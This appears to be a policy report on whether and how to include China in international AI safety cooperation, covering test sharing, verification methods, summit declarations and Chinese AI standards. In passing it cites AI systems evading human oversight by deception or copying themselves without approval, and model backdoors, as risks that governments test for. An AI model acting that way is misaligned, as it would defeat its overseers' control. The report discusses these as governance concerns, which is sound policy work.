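The term "registration" also covers rules with different purposes in the United States and China. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was designed to catch powerful models, and required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it on biological sequences. China requires companies to register services that could influence or mobilise the public.

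The paper's American evidence is also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, prominent among them Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect more continuity in US work on technical standards, chip controls and occasional negotiations with Beijing. They also did not calculate how often their coders agreed, which makes the grades harder to check.

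Some proponents of limited engagement recommend four kinds of talks. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would work on the safety of ordinary commercial products. Industry groups that label AI-generated content would bring in Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Unofficial dialogues would discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI.

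Bucknall and colleagues rate tests for dangerous capabilities among the riskier things to share, which seems to conflict with the proposal for government talks. The two papers are compatible if the governments discuss which dangers to test for and what results would be unacceptable, but keep the tests themselves secret.

### A shared protocol and a secret test

Suppose the United States and China both want to know whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. They could agree on a protocol under which developers test for this before release, a separate team repeats the test, and any developer whose model gives serious help tells its own government and delays the release. Alternatively, the two countries could exchange details of the test, including the questions, the experts' answers, the testers' methods and the results.

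The protocol does not make AI more capable, and the details add little directly, but developers can use a difficult set of questions as a training target. A government that secretly wanted a model capable of weapons work would find such questions very useful, because the model's answers would show whether the work was succeeding.

The details could also help the rival catch up. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, which is called elicitation, because an attacker would do the same. Their methods work for everyone else too. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival that learns such a method may get a similar improvement from its own models without new research.

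The most serious problem with sharing this biological weapons test is that its questions would reveal secrets from outside AI, such as which steps in making a weapon experts consider hardest and perhaps what a country's defences can detect. A protocol only needs to name biological weapons as a subject. Sharing a protocol also gives a partner no access to any AI system, whereas a joint test might let foreign staff use an unreleased model.

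On these criteria the two countries should share the protocol but keep the test secret. But a protocol alone gives limited reassurance, because a developer could follow it with easy questions and report that its model passed. The Canadian AI safety institute has suggested a compromise called "selective disclosure", according to the UK AISI page *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers would publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and tricks for defeating a model's safeguards. The two countries could also compare methods on a harmless subject, such as false or biased answers, to see whether each other's testers are competent.

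Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) make a similar distinction for cooperation among the institutes in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They think it is low-risk for institutes to share how they are set up, which models they test, what counts as an incident, and their testing software. They expect institutes to be reluctant to share elicitation techniques and details of how a company built its model.

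### Checking a promise without seeing the model

Verification matters most when the reward for racing ahead is large. But no leading developer would let inspectors examine its models, which is the obvious way to catch a cheating rival.

Checking a claim about a model is a narrower task than examining the model. An inspector who wants to find out what data a company used has to see a great deal. But if the company states that it trained the model on a particular dataset, the check needs to produce only a yes or a no. The Open Skies Treaty limits inspection similarly. Its members may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knows beforehand how much the others will see.

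Cryptography offers one way for a company to prove an AI model's test score to the other side without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. It then runs an agreed test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the model with that fingerprint achieved the stated score. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. The proof also covers only the model the company chose to test, so someone still has to establish that customers are using the same one.

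Another method is to run the test in a sealed computing environment. The tester puts in its questions, the company puts in its model, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest this can keep the questions private. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, which would be hard for Beijing if an American company designed it.

Governments could also monitor computing power, since training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. The chips could record how they were used, and inspectors would compare that record with the company's own account. Some proposed designs would do this without revealing how the chips are built. But the record is useless if the owner can tamper with the chips, so governments would want another check, such as spot inspections of chip shipments. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described this work as "nascent".

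The most ambitious goal is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will always behave as specified. Engineers have used it on software for decades, but it struggles with very large programs, and the methods have been judged "severely underdeveloped" for AI, so nobody can prove that a language model will never help to make a weapon. All these techniques can also test only what a company or government has declared, which leaves intelligence agencies to find any data centre that a government has hidden.

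The United States and China could research ways to verify limits on AI without first agreeing to any limits. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways of verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. If American and Chinese engineers did the same for AI, they would find out whether a promise to slow down could be checked, without committing either government to make one.

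### The institutes' network

The main international group for testing advanced AI does not include China. Several governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members, both then and in July 2026, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

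The network changed its name in December 2025, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes it as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The new name drops "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes that year.

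China's absence predates the new name, so none of this explains it. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists several explanations that observers offered in private. Bureaucratic friction may have delayed Chinese officials in setting up an institute, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina found the true story unclear.

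Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose main job is to represent the country abroad. The association had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, according to Longterm Wiki. But Singer and colleagues expected trouble with the United States in particular, because the future of the American institute was uncertain, the Trump administration preferred to talk about opportunity, and attitudes in both countries were hawkish. China does not appear in the network's announcements of December 2025 or July 2026.

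Adan and colleagues proposed a way to bring China in gradually. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. China could be an associate member, joining working groups and receiving some shared material but not voting. If that was too much, the network could admit particular Chinese universities, laboratories or scientists as observers. They thought short projects with a fixed end would suit such newcomers best, because a failure would do little harm and members could then judge whether to try again.

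The network is at least a partial test of the argument that leaving China out produces stronger agreements. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, 20 months after its first meeting. The guidance contains advice for independent testers on choosing tests, making results comparable, eliciting a model's full abilities and keeping records. It is useful, but it was slow to produce and is not binding, so China's involvement was not what prevented a stricter agreement. Because the network published the guidance, Chinese testers can follow it, but they had no part in writing it, and following it gives them no access to the members' unpublished results.

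### Objections from both sides

Supporters of exclusion doubt that anyone can separate safety from capability. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model using people's preferences between its answers. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful text, but also much better at following instructions, which is what customers pay for. Even a technique that leaves a model's abilities unchanged could help a rival by making the model reliable enough for its military to put in charge of drones.

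The usual answer is that governments can leave such research out of the talks. Bucknall and colleagues' four areas do not include methods for training safer models, where the overlap with capability is greatest. Secrecy would not have worked for RLHF anyway, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. But better training methods might do more to prevent a disaster than any protocol, and limited engagement excludes them from the talks.

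Cooperation can do damage even if no information leaks. The British and American institutes get much of their knowledge from companies that voluntarily show them unreleased models. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to do this if they expect the institute to pass the results on. An institute that shared too freely with China, or even with allies, might therefore learn less about its own country's models.

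Supporters of inclusion object that a partial invitation can destroy the trust it is meant to build. A government that is invited to the general discussion but must leave before the practical one may conclude that the others want its name rather than its participation. A seat without a vote would be especially hard to offer to Chinese officials, whose central demand is an equal voice. And if they did delay their institute for fear of a snub, the network's choice of whom to invite delayed the body its members needed to talk to.

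Supporters of limited engagement can reply that trust between rivals usually follows successful dealings, and that small projects are the least risky way to begin. That is reasonable, provided the list of permitted subjects can grow. If the list stays the same however well the projects go, China has little reason to value its place, and limited engagement becomes little different from exclusion.

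### Four questions that divide the positions

People who share the same fears about AI can still disagree about China, because they answer four factual questions differently.

1. Does including China produce anything of substance? Supporters of inclusion need to show that its presence leads to commitments that change what developers do, and not just to a longer list of countries under a vague text.

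2. Does China act on what it has agreed to? If Chinese regulators and companies test for the dangers named at Bletchley, Truss's objection loses most of its force. If they do not, any future agreement will need verification from the start, and much of the technology for that does not exist yet.

3. Does cooperation on safety give away an advantage? This is the question on which limited engagement depends most. If every useful exchange also strengthens the Chinese state, no subject is safe enough to share. If hardly any does, there is little reason to keep China out of the rest.

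4. Which forum works? Governments can meet at summits, in the United Nations, in a small technical network, in China's own organisation or in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. A forum may suit one task and fail at another. A body with 193 members is a poor place to discuss how to test for biological weapons, and two governments alone cannot speak for the countries that will have to live with the results. Supporters of inclusion and of exclusion often argue as if China must be either in or out of everything, but it could belong in some of these forums and not in others.

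## Which declarations China has joined and which it has not

Comparing the texts China accepted with those it did not is one way to test whether including it produces substantive agreements. The table below covers 14 government decisions made at summits or the United Nations between February 2023 and February 2026. China accepted eight. The six it did not accept include the most detailed texts on dangerous capabilities and on military AI, as a critic of inclusion would predict. But China was not invited to take part in at least one of the six, and since the start of 2025 the United States has turned down more of these texts than China has.

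A government attends a meeting by sending a delegation, which commits it to nothing. It endorses a text by letting the organisers put its name underneath. The table says "signed" for Paris because the organisers called the names on their list "signatories", though the act was much the same as endorsing. The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions without signatures, by consensus unless a member asks for a vote. Countries can co-sponsor a resolution to show active support.

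| Date | Forum | Document | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Feb 2023, revised Nov 2023 | US initiative, open to other states | Political declaration on military AI | Did not endorse | Proposed | Endorsed |
| 1 Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Bletchley Declaration | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
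| 2 Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Model-testing plan | Did not join | Joined | Joined |
| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on safe AI for development | Co-sponsored | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, leaders | Seoul Declaration | Not invited | Agreed | Agreed |
| 22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, ministers | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended, did not adopt | Adopted | Adopted |
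| Jul 2024 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on AI capacity-building | Proposed | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Sep 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | Blueprint for Action | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |
| Aug 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | No vote taken | No vote taken | No vote taken |
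| Feb 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | Summit declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Feb 2026 | UN General Assembly | Appointment of the scientific panel | For | Against | For |
| Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the first summit after Bletchley. On 21 May 2024, leaders met online and agreed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent that led to the network of AI safety institutes. China joined neither, but it did not refuse to. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day.

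The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that Chinese officials, academics, companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting in person, and that China "engaged in" the day's discussions on AI safety. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China did not.

Two official lists make China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement look deliberate. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. All except China adopted the statement. Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 25 also adopted the Seoul statement. The other three were China, Brazil and Ireland,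 though the EU represented Ireland in Seoul.

In its account, Britain gave no reason for China's absence from the list and said only that it looked forward to "continued engagement with China". Two details in the statement could explain the decision, though both explanations are guesses. First, ministers said they were building on priorities that leaders had discussed the day before, in a session China could not attend. Chinese officials object to this kind of procedure when they ask for an equal voice. Second, the governments planned to share testing datasets through their safety institutes, and China had no such institute in 2024.

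Sixteen AI companies separately promised in Seoul to publish how they would measure and manage severe risks. At least one was Chinese, so a Chinese developer accepted more specific commitments that week than its government did.

### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and 57 other countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing had told the meeting that China would work with others to safeguard security and share the achievements of AI, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster.

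The list of signatories in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the French president's office, named Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and mixed governments with bodies such as the software company Hugging Face. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

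The United States had not given a reason when Reuters reported the two absences, but Vance's attack on regulation at the summit suggests one. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The British government also objected that the text, which China accepted, did too little to define global governance or to deal with AI's effects on national security.

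The British complaint was fair. The Paris Statement gives safety one short paragraph, which commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises further work on transparency and on risks to reliable information. Most of the rest is about access to AI, jobs, energy and digital divides.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is even less demanding. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including the United States, Britain and China. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and repeatedly "takes note" of a charter, a platform or a set of principles. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "human rights". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

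The declaration does contain something close to China's equal-rights position. Its endorsers recognise the importance of affordable AI resources for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", and they promise to respect national sovereignty. The Trump administration accepted this language although it had refused to sign in Paris. Accepting it committed the administration to little, since the text does not require anyone to sell chips. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

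### Military AI

The civilian summits do not cover military AI, and a footnote to the Paris Statement states this. A separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers it. At the first REAIM meeting, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined about 60 countries in endorsing a call to action that DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes as "modest".

The United States used the same meeting to launch its own political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomous weapons. By late 2024 nearly 60 countries, including Britain, had endorsed it. It is not binding, but the steps it sets out for governments are fairly practical: having senior officials review the most consequential systems, testing those systems, and being able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. Washington wrote the text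 before inviting others to join, so for China, endorsing it would have meant accepting American rules on a subject where the Chinese and American armed forces treat each other as the likely enemy.

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul in September 2024 and produced the Blueprint for Action. Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, described its guidelines as more practical than the previous year's, though still not legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the earlier summit had been about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action.

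China took part in a ministerial dialogue but did not endorse the Blueprint. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 endorsements, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Of the 96 countries that sent government representatives, about 35 therefore did not endorse it. India and Israel were among them, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

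Beijing did not explain its decision at the time. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment (*China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). The foreign ministry later said that China wanted an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance", which is a general preference and doesn't identify a fault in the Blueprint. The Global Times (2024), a state newspaper, accused foreign media of hyping the matter. The Canadian foundation thought China had opted out "likely for strategic reasons", but that explanation is general enough to fit almost any decision about weapons.

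AFP's headline highlights the passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Blueprint also covers, among other things, compliance with international law and risk assessment, so China's refusal to endorse the whole text does not show which part it disliked. There was some reason to suspect the nuclear passage. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) recalled that the White House had earlier said China would not commit to keeping nuclear decisions with humans. But two months after the refusal, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either the nuclear passage had not been the obstacle, or China preferred to make that promise directly to the United States.

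Support fell sharply at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. Britain was among them, but this time the United States joined China in not endorsing it. Some delegates thought strained relations between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of joint texts, but this does little to explain China's decision. Kenya will host the fourth summit in April 2027.

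### The United Nations

China has been most active at the UN, where it has a vote on every text and can propose its own. In March 2024 the United States put forward the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it. In July, China put forward a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and over 140 countries co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and neither covers military uses.

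These resolutions are the clearest cases of the United States and China accepting each other's texts. The American one addressed development but also asked governments to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. China could support it with little risk because such General Assembly resolutions are not binding. China followed up on its own resolution in September 2024, when it held a meeting with Zambia on capacity-building alongside the Assembly and announced an action plan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on September 26, 2024* (2024).

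The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance both come from the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. China and the other signatories in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to both. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution setting them up, without a vote. The following month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

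In February 2026, the United States called for a vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats said the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The panel only assesses evidence, and neither it nor the Dialogue can order a government to do anything, so the vote is stronger evidence of American distrust of UN bodies than of China's willingness to accept limits.

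### Bletchley and Seoul side by side

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the best text without China to compare with the Bletchley Declaration, because nearly the same countries issued it on the same subject six months later. Its full text is in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, with China | Seoul Ministerial Statement, without China |
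|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | "severe" |
| Misuse | Concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Help for non-state actors to make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons |
| Loss of control | Unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent | Evading human oversight by deception, or copying itself without human approval |
| Thresholds | None | A plan to identify them, with proposals before the Paris summit |
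| Duties on companies | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | A "particular responsibility" for safety, with governments promoting outside evaluations |
| Human rights | Welcomes efforts to protect rights and freedoms | Hopes AI will protect them, and affirms acting consistently with human rights law |

The Seoul text is more useful to people who test models than a text that names only a field of risk, such as "biotechnology". A tester can design an experiment to see whether a model helps a terrorist produce a nerve agent or copies itself without permission. The ministers also set themselves the task of establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and of working out with companies and scientists when a risk becomes severe enough to need safeguards.

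The Bletchley Declaration is stronger than the Seoul ministerial statement in places. It uses the word "catastrophic", which the Seoul ministers avoided, and names cyberattacks as a particular concern. It also states companies' responsibility a little more forcefully, though neither text requires companies to do anything.

The two texts differ little in their human-rights language, so that language is unlikely to have kept China out of the Seoul ministers' statement. China accepted such language at Bletchley and more of it in Paris, where the signatories called for AI that is "human rights based" and referred to human rights law. The Seoul leaders' declaration, issued the day before the ministers' statement, went further by referring to the protection of "democratic values", a phrase missing from the ministers' text. The drafters may have left it out in the hope that China would join, although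 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which did adopt the ministers' text, would have had their own reasons to avoid it.

In this pair, the text China joined is the vaguer one. The same is true of the military summits, where China endorsed the call to action from The Hague but not the later, more practical Blueprint. But neither case shows that China made the earlier text vague.

The second meeting in a series should produce more detail than the first, and the Seoul ministers could build on six months of work since Bletchley, including an interim scientific report that the Bletchley governments had commissioned. If the two summits had happened in the opposite order, the ministers might have written the same text with China's agreement.

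China may instead have declined because the statement was detailed, rather than the statement being detailed because China was absent. The two explanations lead to different advice about whom to invite. If requiring China's consent weakens a text, the remedy is to stop requiring it, which the Seoul organisers did with Chinese officials at the meeting.

A better test would compare two groups drafting on the same subject at the same time, only one of which needed China's agreement. No case in the record is close enough to that. Even the Bletchley testing plan had a narrower subject than the Declaration.

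The later New Delhi Declaration is also evidence against blaming China for every weak text. It is the vaguest of the civilian summit declarations, but by then the United States had turned against international AI regulation, and India wanted a text that some 90 countries could endorse. Leaving China out would probably have changed very little.

The Seoul text's greater precision may have been a short-lived advantage. The ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for consideration before Paris, but the Paris Statement contains no thresholds and mentions no such proposals. The Seoul text was still only a promise, and leaving China out gave no one the means to enforce it.

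### What China tends to accept

China has often joined texts that address development or give the UN a larger role. It supported both 2024 General Assembly resolutions and the Paris and New Delhi texts, all of which stress access for poorer countries. Its support fits what its officials say they want and requires no sacrifice, since China expects to be one of the suppliers.

Several entries in the table do not fit the pattern. China joined the Bletchley Declaration, which is mainly about frontier risk and came from a British summit, and the call to action from The Hague, which is about war. It did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, even though that statement has a whole section on inclusivity, with promises to share the benefits of AI equitably, bridge digital divides and help developing countries design their own systems.

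The demands a text places on governments predict China's choices rather better. China has joined texts that state principles and leave each government to apply them, and has stayed out of those that describe how governments should test models, share results or run their armed forces. Who drafts the text seems to matter too, because most of the detailed texts came from the United States or its allies. The table has too few cases to separate the two influences. A detailed safety text written at the UN or by China would help, but none of the UN texts in the table is that detailed.

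The American record depends mostly on who is president. Under Biden, the United States joined every text in the table. Since January 2025 it has declined the Paris Statement and the A Coruña declaration, voted against the UN panel's membership, and endorsed only the New Delhi Declaration. Supporters of including China can fairly ask why its absences should disqualify it from future talks if America's do not. Critics can reply that the United States has stayed in the network of institutes that tests models, while China has never been a member.

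China has also taken part in the International AI Safety Report, which is much more technically detailed than any of these declarations. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit's "State of the Science" plan and reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause harm. Yi Zeng was on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the senior advisers.

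China kept this role even though it had not adopted the Seoul statement, in which ministers resolved to support future editions of the report. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its writers decide its content rather than governments. China could therefore contribute to a frank account of the dangers without promising to act on them. Its participation contributes to the common understanding Sunak wanted, but cannot show whether Chinese regulators or companies act on the report's findings.

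## Whether China acts on its safety commitments

In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the other governments resolved to build national policies on frontier AI risk, alongside more transparency from companies, ways of testing models, and public bodies able to do testing and research. China has taken some action in each of these areas. But its binding rules mainly govern what AI services may tell the Chinese public, while catastrophic risks appear in guidance and voluntary commitments. Some Western governments and companies do little better by the same standard.

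| Chinese measure | Date | Legal force | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding | Not a subject |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | Guidance | Covered, in more detail since the revision |
| Safety commitments by 17 companies | December 2024, renewed July 2025 | Voluntary | Covered, much as in the Seoul company commitments |
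| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Voluntary | Main subject |
| National standard for generative AI services | In force November 2025 | Recommended, but supports compulsory assessments | Absent from the test categories |
| Rules on human-like AI services | In force July 2026 | Binding | Not a subject |

### Binding rules on AI services

China's main regulations on chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures, took effect more than two months before the Bletchley summit. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could sway or mobilise the public. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that separate test requirements specify what this assessment involves.

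TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafted those requirements. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) is dated 11 October 2023, three weeks before Bletchley. The committee finished a first version in February 2024. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But the standard is meant to support registration and testing, and a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to satisfy the regulator on both.

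It is hard to know how strictly regulators apply these rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the standard's tougher measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a 2025 report that describes Chinese enforcement as "selective and uneven" campaigns that follow state or party mandates.

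The newest binding rules show that Chinese companies respond when they expect enforcement. Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They include a ban on AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. No Chinese rule on biological weapons or loss of control has yet made a company withdraw a product in this way.

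China has also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause is in a chapter on what the state will support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it gives developers no new duties and does not address the use of AI in cyberattacks.

### What the required tests look for

The 2025 standard lists 31 categories of unsafe content. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, with a minimum number for each.

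| Group | Categories | Examples | Minimum questions per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
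| Specialised services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

None of the categories mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception by an AI system or loss of human control. A tester could ask about nerve agents under "terrorism" or "endangering national security", but a company could also fill its quota for both categories with questions about slogans.

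Political censorship is a smaller part of the list than critics sometimes suggest. Three of the 31 categories directly protect the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Two more, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are vague enough for officials to use politically. Most of the others would be familiar to lawyers at Western companies. The political categories still get disproportionate attention, because companies must also keep a list of banned keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values categories and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

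Companies need a second set of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to talk about politics. A third set of at least 500 contains questions the model should refuse.

The pass mark is the weakest part of the standard as protection against catastrophe. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. If one category had 50 of the 2,000 questions and a company sampled in proportion, a model could fail every question in that category, 2.5% of the total, and still pass. A percentage threshold is tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, where the harm grows with the number of bad ones, but it makes little sense for weapons, where one accurate answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

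Some of the other requirements would help with more serious risks. Companies have to check their models regularly for back doors, watch for attempts to manipulate them, and have procedures for repeating the safety assessment after an important update. Still, the standard's idea of danger differs from the Bletchley Declaration's. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That seems right about the rules on subversion, but much less so about the rules on privacy or back doors.

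### Guidance on catastrophic risks

Chinese experts discuss the Bletchley risks much more openly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by two bodies under the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the September 2025 revision with the first edition, released a year earlier, and finds new material on the misuse of openly released models. The drafters say these models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They also warn that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggest keeping sensitive information about such weapons out of training data.

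To prevent loss of control, the drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These ideas are sensible but limited. An off switch would not stop an AI system that had already copied itself elsewhere, and for dangerous open models, the drafters mainly propose that developers assess them better.

The Framework is not binding, but it could lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States does. Four months after the first edition, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the revision came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how capable a system is, what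 people use it for and how widely they use it.

TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In 2026 the committee made the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, one of its six priorities. A report on agents proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

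Other evidence suggests that catastrophic risk is still a low priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as medium to low, on the grounds that it was unlikely to happen soon. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after meetings at the World AI Conference in July 2026, found that the authorities were still mainly concerned with information security and content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or systems escaping human control. The Framework therefore shows what Chinese experts have put on the agenda, but it is weak evidence of what regulators will demand.

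### What companies promise and disclose

The national standard requires companies to tell users about the limits of a service, summarize the models and algorithms behind it, and explain what personal data they collect. Companies do not have to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities or what they would do if they found any, although the Bletchley governments encouraged that kind of openness.

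In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments that closely follow the ones AI companies had made in Seoul that May. Companies repeated the commitments at the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports this and adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Concordia AI also records a set of commitments on AI agents with 13 Chinese signatories.

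Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is the clearest case of a company doing little to keep a safety promise. Two months after its chief executive signed the scientists' Beijing statement on red lines, the company joined the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. It had not published one by June 2026.

The Chinese laboratories the Asia Society spoke to generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. If so, the content of the rules matters more, because companies will test for what regulators ask about. Several people in those meetings blamed American chip controls for leaving Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. They may be partly right, but a shortage of chips doesn't prevent a laboratory from writing a safety policy.

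### Public testing and research

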